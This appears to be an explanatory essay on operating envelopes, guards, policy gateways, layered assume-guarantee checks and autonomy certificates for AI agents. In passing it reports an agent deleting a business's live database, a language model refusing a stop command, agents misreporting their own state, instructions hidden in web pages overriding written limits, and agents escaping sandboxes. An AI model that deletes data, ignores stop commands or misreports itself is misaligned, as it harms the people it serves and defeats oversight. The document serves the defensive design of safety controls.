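*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes an operational design domain (ODD) for AI systems in general. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for Trail of Bits, a security company. Her main argument is that assessing a general-purpose model with no stated use is intractable, because the assessor would have to consider every use that people might find for it. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with its severity, and both depend on the use. For example, a wrong number that would be harmless in a limerick could kill someone if it appeared in a prescription.

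She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She thinks insisting on evaluating AI models for all conceivable tasks first would be unproductive and contrary to safety practice. The comparison is a little too simple, since aviation authorities also certify engines separately from aircraft. But an engine's certificate includes its own operating limits, so the example still supports bounded claims.

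Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with a system doing what people intend. A debt-collection agent could do exactly what its owner wants and still ruin the people it pursues. Safety engineers look for harm from malfunctions and also for harm that a system could cause while working as specified. To find the second kind, they need to know who will be affected, and they can't learn that by testing the model on its own.

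Stating a system's use reduces what an assessor must test, but not to a finite set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) treats listing every driving situation as impossible and instead calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. An assessor can't apply even this weaker standard to a general-purpose model, because no design specifies which scenarios are essential.

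### From five categories to a list of hazards

Khlaaf replaces roads and weather with five categories. The table shows what each one covers and how she applies it to a program that checks images for skin cancer.

| Category | What belongs in it | Entry for the skin-cancer program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 17 fields, such as health, law and finance | Human health |
| Users | People who use the system, people it makes judgements about, owners of the data and the model, human overseers | End user |
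| Vector | Where a hazard can enter: physical equipment, data, model, software, interface or deployment | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | 19 traits, such as race, age and disability | Race |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose, such as data, computing power or money | Data |

Assessors first pick an application and a level of the system to examine, such as its training or its interface. They then work through the other categories and ask what could go wrong in each combination. In the example, the hazard they find by combining health, training data and race is a program trained on too few images of darker skin. The program is more likely to miss a cancer when someone uses it on a patient who isn't white. An average accuracy score could hide this if most of the test images showed light skin.

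The team rates each hazard for severity and likelihood, chooses measures to reduce it, and rates it again, repeating these steps until no unacceptable risk remains. The skin-cancer hazard in Khlaaf's template has a rating of 2B, which means critical and probable.

Stating the application reduces the work of assessing a model. The main entries in her lists cover 8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 characteristics and 7 assets, which gives roughly 6,384 combinations for one application and 108,528 for all 17. Most combinations are empty, and no team would check them one by one, but assessing a model for every application would still mean looking in 17 times as many places.

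The ratings are the weakest part of Khlaaf's method. A rating of 2B requires a probability, but she considers estimating such probabilities an open problem and leaves it out of her paper. Developers can therefore use her method to decide which hazards to fix first, but not to obtain the figure r in a bounded safety claim.

Khlaaf's categories also differ from the entries in a car's ODD, which are conditions the car can check before it starts to drive itself, such as "rain up to 5 mm an hour". Most of her entries describe who might suffer harm or where the harm might come from. A clinic could turn the skin-cancer hazard into a limit by refusing to use the program on darker skin, but this would deny some patients the service, and collecting better training data would be fairer.

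Khlaaf did not write the list for agents that use tools. The "agents" in her second category are people, and "tooling" appears only as an asset to protect. No category covers the actions a system may take or how long it may work unsupervised. For the online shop's complaints agent, an assessor using her list would identify money as an asset and the payment interface as a vector, but would make the same entries whether refunds were capped at £50 or had no cap. Khlaaf encourages others to add categories, and a later proposal describes agents by their tools, permissions and task length.

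### Smaller domains with their own guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody understands the inner workings of AI components well enough to vouch for them, and that testing alone cannot provide the confidence that critical systems need. They would therefore surround an AI component with guards, simpler components that can override it when it goes wrong. Engineers can build and check some of these guards by conventional methods.

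This approach needs a stated use because engineers must define what counts as a failure before they can build a guard against it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that when a system has a specific function, engineers can predict its hazards from that function and the system's surroundings. A specific function can also remove hazards. For example, a system that gives medical advice never needs instructions for making chemical weapons, so its builders can prevent it from sending requests for them to the underlying language model.

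However, a guard simple enough to trust may also be crude. Emergency braking triggered by radar could work well in slow traffic but intervene too late or unnecessarily on a fast road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the ODD into "micro-ODDs", a term they take from earlier work, and giving each one its own guard. In traffic, the guard might still be radar with emergency braking. On a highway, it might use longer-range cameras with non-AI image processing and adjust the car's speed. A detector would recognise which micro-ODD the car was in and select the right guard.

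An ordinary ODD defines when a car should stop driving itself, and micro-ODDs also define which safeguard it should use while it continues. Engineers set the boundaries of micro-ODDs according to what each safeguard can detect and do, so the boundaries need not match the human categories of road and weather that Ryan and McDermid distrust.

The idea suits some parts of an agent's work very well. Before the shop's agent issues a refund, a guard could compare the amount with the order. Before it sends an email, another guard could check that the recipient has an open complaint. The software already has the name of the tool the model requested, so choosing the guard is easier than on the road. Checking any promises in the email is much harder and would probably require another language model. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards often need AI for perception, which weakens the assurance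 they provide. They offer micro-ODDs as a design to explore, without evidence of how well it works.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Engineers who train a system on examples can also find its limits by asking where they have enough examples. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to aircraft and contrasts it with the driving industry's practice of developing ODDs from scenarios.

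An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of combinations of altitude and speed at which it must work properly. In one example, a component based on machine learning has to cover take-offs at up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound, and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model, so the model's own operational design domain (ODD) starts at sea level. The software around the model has to recognise take-offs below sea level and keep those inputs from reaching the model.

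The model's envelope is therefore smaller than that of the system that contains it. An agent could work the same way. For example, a shop might accept complaints in any language, let the model handle only those in English and French, and pass the rest to staff.

Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data that a system may meet in operation. Nominal data lie in the interior of the ODD, edge and corner cases lie on its boundary, and outliers lie outside it. A monitor that compares conditions with the written limits will miss two further categories, because they look normal. An "inlier" is an error that produces a plausible value, such as an altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet. A "novelty" meets every listed condition but should have been excluded from the ODD by a parameter that was not listed. The street art that an image-recognition program took for a bus may be an example.

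The limits can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a limit of Mach 0.4 excludes them. Either the designers intended this, or they overlooked a requirement and will discover it in service, when they might have to raise the limit to Mach 0.5.

This method is harder to apply to agents than the flight envelope example suggests. Altitude and speed are numbers, so anyone can check whether a flight is inside the limits. The length and language of a customer's email can also be checked, but they don't help much in predicting whether the email will mislead the agent. Collecting more emails would help developers see what is common, but it wouldn't give them an obvious boundary.

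*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) gives a more general definition that applies to any software. It defines an ODD as the set of pairs (u, c) that satisfy the system's design conditions, where u is the utility the system provides and c is the context. For example, a network might be designed to carry 10 packets of data a second with interference up to a stated level. Including u is useful for agents because an agent that can reliably answer one complaint might not reliably manage a week of them in the same inbox. Developers still have to find a measurable way to describe the context.

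### Limits that people own

Several publications from 2026 apply the driving comparison directly to AI agents. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents in transport, recommends an operational envelope that follows the principle behind J3016. Besides places, traffic and weather, the envelope would specify permitted actions, conditions for human supervision, fallback resources and excluded cases. It would also name the versions of the model and its tools. Waymo's school-bus recall supports this precaution.

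In *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), Cheng Tan, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, works out the comparison for agents that rewrite the code of computer systems. For example, an agent might maintain a cache, a small, fast store of data, and keep improving the rule for discarding old items. People decide what the cache is for, how quickly it must respond and which errors it must never make. Tan treats these limits as the equivalent of the ODD. The agent has full authority to rewrite the rule within them and none outside them.

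Tan's equivalent of the minimal risk condition is a verified fallback. Each new version of the rule must pass a set of checks, and an older, trusted rule stays available. If the new version misbehaves, the system switches back. The system's worst case is then that of the old rule, provided that the switch is quick and reversible and the new version has not corrupted any data. A cache can often meet these conditions, but an agent that has just emailed 10,000 customers cannot, so the equivalence is strongest for work that can be undone.

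Tan also argues from the history of automated driving that "progress came from the envelope, not the model". In Tan's account, better driving software was necessary but not enough. Companies moved from demonstrations to driverless services by specifying ODDs, building ways to validate their cars, covering more scenarios and engineering fallbacks. If Tan is right, agent developers can make useful safety claims before anyone builds a model that never errs.

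The lesson is plausible, but Tan has no data that separate the envelope's contribution from the software's. Waymo's record includes examples of both, with flood restrictions for the envelope and the school-bus correction for the software. An envelope also doesn't remove the difficulty of recognising the limits of one's competence, which Tan thinks is harder than the competence itself and lists among the main unsolved problems for agents.

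Laurent Goujon, chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, makes a similar comparison in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) for agents that run a company's computer systems. In his AAM/5C model, written policies govern what the agents may do, and each policy has a domain of validity, the conditions in which it applies. This domain corresponds to the ODD, and the agent has to escalate decisions that fall outside it. A return to a stable earlier state corresponds to the minimal risk condition.

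In this design, an agent can propose an action but cannot authorise it. If a separate policy engine allows the action, another component issues a digital token that covers only that action and expires in less than a second. Before the action is carried out, a simple program compares it with the token and rejects any mismatch. If the policy engine is unavailable, Goujon lets a pre-approved allowance cover some less critical actions. Irreversible actions always need a person's approval.

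Goujon's sample policy for changing prices implements such a limit in code. The engine rejects a discount above the approved cap for that kind of product. It also rejects any change if its information about the situation is missing, improperly signed or at least a minute old. The agent scores how well its proposal fits the company's goals. A low score can tighten the cap, but a high score can't loosen it, because a compromised agent could report any score. Monitors in cars have to allow for faulty sensors, and Goujon adds protection against an agent that misreports its own state.

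Goujon describes the book as conceptual, and its performance figures are targets rather than measured results. But the sample policy shows that a company can turn part of an envelope into rules that a computer can enforce. This works because a discount is a number and the company controls the system that changes prices.

### A system sold for any task

All these proposals need someone to say what the system is for, and critics can object that a general-purpose system has no intended use to declare. The same difficulty arises under the EU's AI Act, which makes many duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that this concept fits awkwardly with the general-purpose systems of companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

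The usual reply is that each deployment has an intended use even if the model doesn't. A hospital that uses a language model to answer patients' questions knows who the patients are, what they tend to ask and which staff can check the answers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a safety case traditionally concerns "a given application in a given operating environment". They criticise AI developers for borrowing the term while relying too heavily on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

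An experiment with voice-controlled driving supports the reply. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken commands into instructions for the car. They gave each model 30 commands, split equally between highways, junctions and parking. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, while others took many seconds. The experiment was meant to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they would happen on the road. A refusal or a ten-second wait is usually a minor nuisance in a chatbot, but either could cause a crash in a car. An assessor who didn't know that the model would control a vehicle would probably overlook both hazards.

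But knowing the use doesn't give the deployer all the evidence it needs. In *What's Your Context* (2025), Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn that general-purpose AI can be too complex for established, context-specific safety methods. A carmaker that buys access to a closed model has little control over its training data or design. It can discover that the model sometimes fails to stop, but may be unable to find or correct the cause. The carmaker can still declare an envelope, but it may lack the evidence to claim that the model is safe inside it.

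The reply is weaker for a personal assistant sold for any task. Suppose the assistant has access to a subscriber's email, browser and payment card. The subscriber asks it to book a holiday in the morning, explain a chest pain in the afternoon and dispute a tax bill in the evening. Each request has a purpose, but nobody knew that purpose when the provider tested the assistant, and the subscriber won't carry out a hazard analysis before making it.

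The provider could exclude the riskier uses in its terms. Bertuzzi reported that some providers were already doing this to reduce their exposure to regulation. But if the assistant still answers questions about chest pain, the exclusion resembles the road limits in Tesla's manual, which drivers could ignore. The provider could instead assess every use it expects, as Khlaaf requires for models deployed in many domains, but this brings back much of the work that declaring a use was supposed to avoid.

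A better option is to declare what the assistant can access. A £50 limit on payments applies whether the subscriber is buying a train ticket or medicine, and the provider can enforce it without knowing which. However, the limit doesn't prevent bad medical advice, because giving advice doesn't require a payment. The reply therefore works well for an agent that a business sets up for a particular job. For a general assistant, it covers some harmful actions but not harmful answers.

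Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a stated use is not enough for general-purpose AI. They want protections that apply in all circumstances, with further constraints when the application is known. They argue that a model used in many applications will face more demands in total than it would in any one of them, so it should perhaps meet a higher standard of assurance, though that seems harder to achieve. On their view, a provider selling an assistant for any task would need to declare an envelope and also support a claim about the model itself.

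## Stating an agent's envelope as tools, permissions and task length

Some engineers think an operating envelope is worth declaring only if its limits are precise and software outside the model enforces them, as a payment system can enforce a £50 cap.

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, puts this view most bluntly in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He wants a deterministic layer around each agent that controls which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Amazon Web Services sells controls of this kind. Brooker thinks training and careful prompting help an agent do its job but are not enough for safety, because the flexibility people value in agents also makes them hard to constrain from the inside. In his design, the agent runs in an isolated environment whose network settings block all traffic except through a single gateway, which checks every tool call against a written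 policy.

One of Brooker's examples is a policy that caps each refund at the original purchase price and allows one refund per order. Under this policy, a shop with 1,000 orders averaging £40 can lose at most £40,000 to mistaken refunds. This limit doesn't depend on how often the agent makes mistakes or whether a new trick can fool it, but it does require both rules. His sample code permits any refund below 500 but doesn't count refunds, so on its own it would allow a hundred refunds of 499 on the same order.

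Even with both rules, the policy allows an agent to refund every customer in full, whether or not they deserve it. A more elaborate proposal adds checks on the user's request and the agent's situation.

### An ODD with an adjustable envelope

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapt the ODD to agents built on language models. They define W as the set of all situations an agent could reach in use, and the ODD as the subset of W in which the agent is certified to act.

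The running example is a robot in a care home for elderly people. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, bring water if they need it, and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model turns this request into a plan.

Five kinds of condition determine whether the robot is inside its ODD. Three resemble the conditions for a car: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and the context, such as the time of day and how many people are around. Bensalem and colleagues add governance (who has authorised what and where) and social norms such as privacy, because an agent works inside an institution. For example, if management has closed a crowded corridor to the robot until the evening, the corridor is outside its ODD until then, even if the robot is able to cross it.

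Being inside the ODD settles whether the agent may act at all. How freely it may act depends on a second object, the autonomy envelope:

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H).

Here ŵ is the system's estimate of the current situation, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. Because the envelope depends on ŵ, it can shrink as conditions get worse without the agent having to stop completely. A car is usually either inside or outside its ODD, although Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs also vary the safeguards with the conditions.

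Bensalem and colleagues give no scale for L and no unit for H. A developer who adopts the envelope has to supply both.

### Three checks at three moments

The architecture has three layers, which run at different times because they need different information.

| Layer | When it checks | What it can know | What it does in the care home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Before the robot looks at its surroundings | The request, the requester's role, the home's policies | Rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours or takes a running camera through a bathroom |
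| Operational | After sensing, before moving | Also the estimated state of the building, and the ODD | Blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously, while the robot moves | Also the robot's actual movements | Holds the robot when a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm |

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single check can cover all three kinds of safety, however well engineers build it. A policy check in the morning can't show that staff will be treating someone in Room 15 at two o'clock, and a look down an empty corridor can't show that a resident will step into it ten seconds later.

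An assume-guarantee contract connects each layer to the next. It states a property that the layer guarantees, with some probability, if an assumption holds. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees that the plan includes only authorised rooms and breaks no policy. The operational layer assumes that the plan meets these conditions, and guarantees that the robot stays inside its ODD. The functional layer assumes that the robot stays inside its ODD, and guarantees that it hits nobody and never pushes too hard.

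The functional layer also reports problems back up to the operational layer. If rearranged furniture blocks the delivery point in Room 18, for example, the robot may need a new plan. The contracts let different specialists certify different layers, and after an accident they help investigators find which guarantee failed.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a proof that three layers are the minimum. But they count a single program that runs the three checks in sequence as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries, so the proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. The practical advice is to check at three moments and keep the results separate so that outsiders can audit each one.

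The design needs some changes for an agent that works only with software. The functional layer deals with collisions and force, which don't arise for a coding agent. The nearest equivalent would be a monitor that runs during each tool call and could, for example, halt a database command after it has deleted more rows than expected. The user layer also requires a plan made before the agent observes anything. Many software agents choose their steps one at a time, so this layer's check would have to run again before every call.

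### From three failure rates to one bound

A task is safe, in this scheme, if all three guarantees hold. Write U, O and F for the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold during a task. The chain rule of probability then gives

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O).

Suppose the user layer fails in 1% of tasks, the operational layer in 0.5% of the remaining tasks, and the functional layer in 0.1% of the tasks left after that. Out of 100,000 tasks, 1,000 fail at the user layer, 495 of the remaining 99,000 fail at the operational layer, and about 99 of the remaining 98,505 fail at the functional layer. That leaves about 98,406 safe tasks, or 98.4%.

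This calculation needs the failure rate of each later layer on the tasks that got through the earlier ones. A developer may know only each layer's failure rate over all tasks. Multiplying those rates would assume that the failures are independent, and they might not be. But the number of tasks with at least one failure can't exceed the total number of failures, so

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.005 + 0.001) = 0.984.

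This bound holds however the failures are related. The true figure is 98.4% if no task fails at more than one layer, and rises to 99% if every operational and functional failure occurs on a task that also fails at the user layer.

Shared failures therefore help here. The three layers check different things, and one failure is enough to make a task unsafe, so fewer tasks are unsafe overall when failures fall on the same task. Engineers usually fear shared failures in backups, because a backup is useless if it fails together with the system it protects. Bensalem and colleagues expect some overlap when several layers depend on the same language model, and they conclude that the bound may then be too pessimistic, though still correct.

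The bound depends mostly on the least reliable layer. Eliminating every functional failure in the example would raise the bound only from 98.4% to 98.5%. For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues assume layer success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, based loosely on published results for other systems, and get a bound of 0.77. If poor sensors cut the operational layer's rate to 0.75, the bound falls to 0.62. Improving the other two layers to 0.99 then raises it only to 0.73.

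One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and the paper presents the result as a better lower bound. For the care robot this gives 0.830, but a lower bound can't exceed the exact value, which is 0.826 by the paper's exact formula once it includes the tasks in which all three layers fail. The chain rule is also exact but gives 0.857 in the paper, so the illustrative inputs can't all describe the same robot. The error doesn't affect the simple bound of one minus the sum of the failure rates.

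### What the bound takes for granted

"Safe" means only that the three guarantees hold. The robot could follow every listed policy, stay inside its ODD and touch nobody while bringing water to a resident who cannot swallow safely, and that visit would count as a success in the calculation. The bound also depends on the first assumption in the chain, so it doesn't cover a request from someone who has stolen a caregiver's login.

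Bensalem and colleagues treat how to obtain the failure rates as the first open problem. Standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples, so they don't apply directly to an agent's run, where each step depends on the earlier ones and the same instruction can produce different plans. The uncertainty in each layer's rate also carries over into the total. If the developer replaces the underlying language model, the contracts keep their form but the developer has to measure every rate again.

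A second problem is drift, because an ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, even slightly. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the violation, but that requires measuring how far apart two behaviours are. Engineers can do this for speed or time, but nobody has a comparable measure for the meaning of a plan written in words, since a small change in wording may leave the meaning intact or change it completely.

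The third problem arises when agents work together. The user layer checks that a human had the authority to make a request, but it doesn't check messages from other agents, and an agent can reach a false conclusion from a series of messages that are each true. Given these gaps, Bensalem and colleagues describe their formulas as a "certification target rather than deployable certificates".

### A bounded claim for a coding agent

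The example claim below uses the same elements for a more common kind of agent, one that fixes reported bugs in an online shop's software. Its figures are invented. The shop's code is in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history.

*While version 3 of the agent fixes reported bugs in the shop's repository within the limits below, it causes harm in at most 1 task in 1,000. Harm means an outage of the shop, a loss of data, or the disclosure of customer data or passwords through the agent's actions. The claim covers nothing outside these limits.*

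| Part of the claim | Sample entry | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Search code, read a file, edit a file, run the tests, propose a change | The kinds of action the agent can request | What the tools can do in combination |
| Repository access | Read one repository; write only to a separate working copy; no passwords for live systems | Where the agent's edits can land | Flaws in an edit that someone later accepts |
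| Network access | Downloads from one approved library of software packages, and no other traffic | Which outside systems the agent can reach | A malicious package in the approved library |
| Step limit | 150 tool calls, then a review | How many actions the agent takes between reviews | The damage that a single call can do |
| Approval points | An engineer approves every new package and every change to the live shop | What reaches customers | An engineer who approves without reading |
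| Excluded conditions | Payment and login folders; folders with customer data; any time the shop is down | The tasks and situations that testers have to cover | Conditions that nobody listed or that the software can't detect |
| Fallback | Reject further tool calls, withdraw the agent's access, keep the working copy, alert an engineer | How long the agent keeps acting after it leaves the envelope | Whatever the agent has already done |

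The software limits leave only a few routes to harm. The agent has no passwords for live systems, so it can't take the shop offline directly, and a harmful edit reaches the shop only if an engineer misses it. Suppose the agent proposes a harmful change in 1% of tasks and engineers miss 5% of those changes. Then 1 task in 2,000 harms the shop by this route, which is half the rate the claim allows. The 5% has to be the miss rate for the agent's own harmful changes, which may look more convincing than the mistakes engineers are used to catching.

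The evidence has to match the limits. The developer would need results from bug fixes in this repository, or very similar ones, with the same version, tools and permissions, and on tasks that run to the full 150 calls. Security testers would try to break each software limit from the agent's side. The developer would also plant harmful changes to measure how many the engineers catch, and trigger the fallback at awkward moments, such as halfway through a test run. Even so, a feasible number of tests might not be enough to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,000.

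The excluded conditions are the easiest part to write badly. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), a Chinese national standard, provides a useful test. Manufacturers must mark each condition as "allowed" or "not allowed", and the driving system must be able to identify each one continuously. For an agent, an exclusion such as "payment code" fails this test until someone lists the folders it covers, and "any time the shop is down" passes only if the agent's software can query a status monitor.

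Some exits from the envelope will happen mid-task. The agent might start fixing a wrong price on a product page and, after 40 calls, trace the cause to the payment folder. The file permissions reject the edit, and the fallback hands the bug and the work so far to an engineer. Without those permissions, excluding the folder would depend on the model detecting that it had left the envelope and stopping.

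The claim could also use the adjustable envelope. On an ordinary day, (L, Π, H) might be "edit without asking", all five tools and 150 calls. In the week before a big sale, when the company allows no changes to the shop, it might be "suggest only", the search and read tools, and 30 calls. The developer could support a separate claim for each setting, and the second claim would need much less evidence about harmful edits.

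### How products express these limits

Most commercial agents already let customers set some limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed the public documentation of 21 products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 had settings for scope, such as which folders or websites an agent can reach. Fifteen asked for a person's approval while the agent worked, and 14 accepted written policies.

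These settings differ greatly in strength, because different parts of the system enforce them. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What enforces the limit | Examples from the survey | What could break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself, following written instructions | The CLAUDE.md file in Anthropic's Claude Code; the rules files in the code editor Cursor | The model misreads the instruction, or follows a contrary one hidden in a web page |
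| The agent's own application | Claude Code's list of blocked commands | A bug in the application, or a successful trick on the model |
| The operating system | The sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which confine a program to certain files and connections | A flaw in the operating system |
| A separate virtual computer | The agents Manus and Devin | An escape from the virtual computer |
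| The cloud platform | Access rules in Amazon Bedrock | A failure of the platform's access control |

Five of the 14 policy features in the survey depend on the model's own compliance. Wang and colleagues compare this to asking the agent to promise to behave.

They also found that stronger limits are harder to write. Ordinary users mostly write plain-language rules, while limits that software enforces usually need a developer or administrator. The customers least able to judge an agent's behaviour therefore tend to get the weakest protection. Many products combine several layers of limits, so a careful administrator can back up each written rule with a software limit.

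Default settings vary too. Codex starts with network access off and can write only inside its workspace, while Aider, an open-source coding agent, has no sandbox. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) explains that Claude Code can read files in its starting folder without asking but needs approval before it changes anything. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

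Lasting permissions are a problem for a safety claim limited to a tested envelope, because each click on "always allow" widens the agent's envelope. Wang and colleagues found only two products, Cursor and OpenClaw, with proper support for narrowing it again, and no product showed users how far permissions had grown during a session. An agent could start the day inside the envelope its developer tested and be well outside it by the afternoon, even though a user approved each expansion. To keep the claim, a company would have to lock the permission settings or treat each expansion as an exit from the tested envelope.

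A badly set limit can be as harmful as a missing one. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database that held a business's live data. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox that allowed writes to live systems during a development task. On their account, the sample claim's entry "no passwords for live systems" would have prevented the deletion if software had enforced it.

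In terms of (L, Π, H), the survey shows that products express Π fairly well through scope settings and part of L through approvals. None of the survey's five categories covers task length (H). Some products may still have step limits, but task length gets far less attention than tools.

### Conditions outside and limits inside

An ODD mostly describes conditions outside the vehicle, such as rain. A manufacturer can't prevent rain, so it can only design the car to detect it and stop. Tools and permissions, by contrast, are parts of the agent system, so whoever sets it up can leave one out. An agent with no email tool needs no monitor to detect whether it has exceeded a limit on email use.

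This makes an agent's limits easier to enforce than a car's, but less informative. A list of tools and permissions defines what the agent can do but gives little information about how difficult its surroundings are. The bug-fixing agent could have identical permissions in two repositories, one tidy and the other full of comments that an attacker planted to mislead it. Evidence from the first might not apply to the second. An agent's envelope therefore also needs to include external conditions, such as the kinds of task, who can write the text that the agent reads, and whether the shop is running normally.

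The data an agent can access can also change while its permission settings stay the same. If a colleague saves a customer list in a repository the agent can read, the agent can then read customer data, even though nobody has changed its permissions.

Regulators of automated driving encountered the same distinction. In March 2020, China proposed the term "operational design conditions" at the UN because it was concerned that the ODD left out the state of the driver. The proposal appears in session reports listed with the *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles* (2019) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the World Forum. In Chinese usage, the ODD covers only the external environment, while operational design conditions also include the state of the vehicle and the people in it. For example, the ODD of a motorway feature might require dry weather, and its operational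 design conditions might also require working sensors and a driver who is awake.

The disagreement continued in a UN working group. Law Insider, a website that collects legal definitions, reproduces some of the group's notes in its entry *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*. China wanted a footnote stating that the ODD refers only to external conditions. The United Kingdom objected that a feature's maximum speed is part of its ODD and isn't external. The Netherlands made a similar point about a lane-keeping system that may drive only in a single lane.

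SAE, the engineering society that wrote the usual definition of an ODD, agreed with China. It considered a feature's maximum driving speed of 60 km/h to be an internal constraint, and permission to use roads with speed limits up to 120 km/h to be an ODD condition. The chair accepted the footnote in square brackets, which left the matter open.

Later texts haven't settled the question either. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), the standard behind the earlier robotaxi table, includes the vehicle itself among the dynamic elements of an ODD, which is why the table listed the robotaxi's own speed. But its annex on operational design conditions adds other internal aspects of the vehicle. A recent proposal for the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, defines the ODD as the conditions a feature "is designed to operate" under and doesn't specify whether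 they are internal or external.

For a car, the argument is mainly about where to write things down, because the manufacturer is responsible for both lists. A UN drafting group agreed in 2020 that manufacturers define the ODD and regulators may restrict it (UNECE, *FRAV informal group status report*, 2020). With agents, one company often builds the system and another sets its permissions. The developer can test the agent without access to live systems, but only the customer can ensure it never gets that access.

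Bensalem and colleagues separate the two by keeping the ODD apart from (L, Π, H), and developers have a practical reason to do the same, since the two need different tests. In the sample claim, "no passwords for live systems" is an access restriction, which a tester can check by trying to get in. "Any time the shop is down" is a condition the agent's software has to detect, so the tester has to find out how quickly it notices an outage and what the agent does until then.

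## The case for certifying the model or the level of human oversight instead

An agent can have the same tools and permissions whether a person checks each of its steps or nobody looks at its work until the next morning. Some researchers therefore want certificates for agents to state how involved the user has to be. Others think the most important safety claims are about the underlying language model, because one model can power thousands of agents and the model's developer sets the limits for few of them.

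### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without the user. They describe five levels, each named after the user's role. In their running example, the agent has the same model, tools, environment and request at every level. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

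| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | How the user can step in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide it, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses data | Edits the agent's work or takes over a task |
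| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or refuses |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

The example supports their main argument that developers choose an agent's autonomy and needn't raise it whenever a better model arrives. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run unattended all day, even though it can do little.

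These levels don't match the ones for cars. An SAE Level 4 car doesn't need anyone ready to take over, while a Level 4 agent still needs a user to approve its consequential actions. "User" here means whoever issues the request, including another AI agent, so a Level 4 agent could get all its approvals from a second model. Anyone who relies on the level as evidence of human oversight would need to know who or what the user is.

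### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a digital certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer would be a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit evaluator METR or a company. The agent would carry the certificate in its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

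To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent behaves at the stated level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to apply again after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though the review could be quicker for a minor change.

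Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's level. The assessor sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is a Level 5 agent. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until the agent passes. The agent's level is the one that matches the least help it needed to pass.

This procedure can rate an agent as restrained when it is only incompetent. An agent that refuses to act without approval will stall in the first round and correctly get Level 4. But an agent that never asks for anything and botches the harder tasks will also fail the first round, and may end up at Level 3 once a person starts advising it. Anyone reading its certificate would then expect it to consult people, when it would carry on without them. To judge safety, an assessor also needs to count how often the agent takes a consequential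 step without asking.

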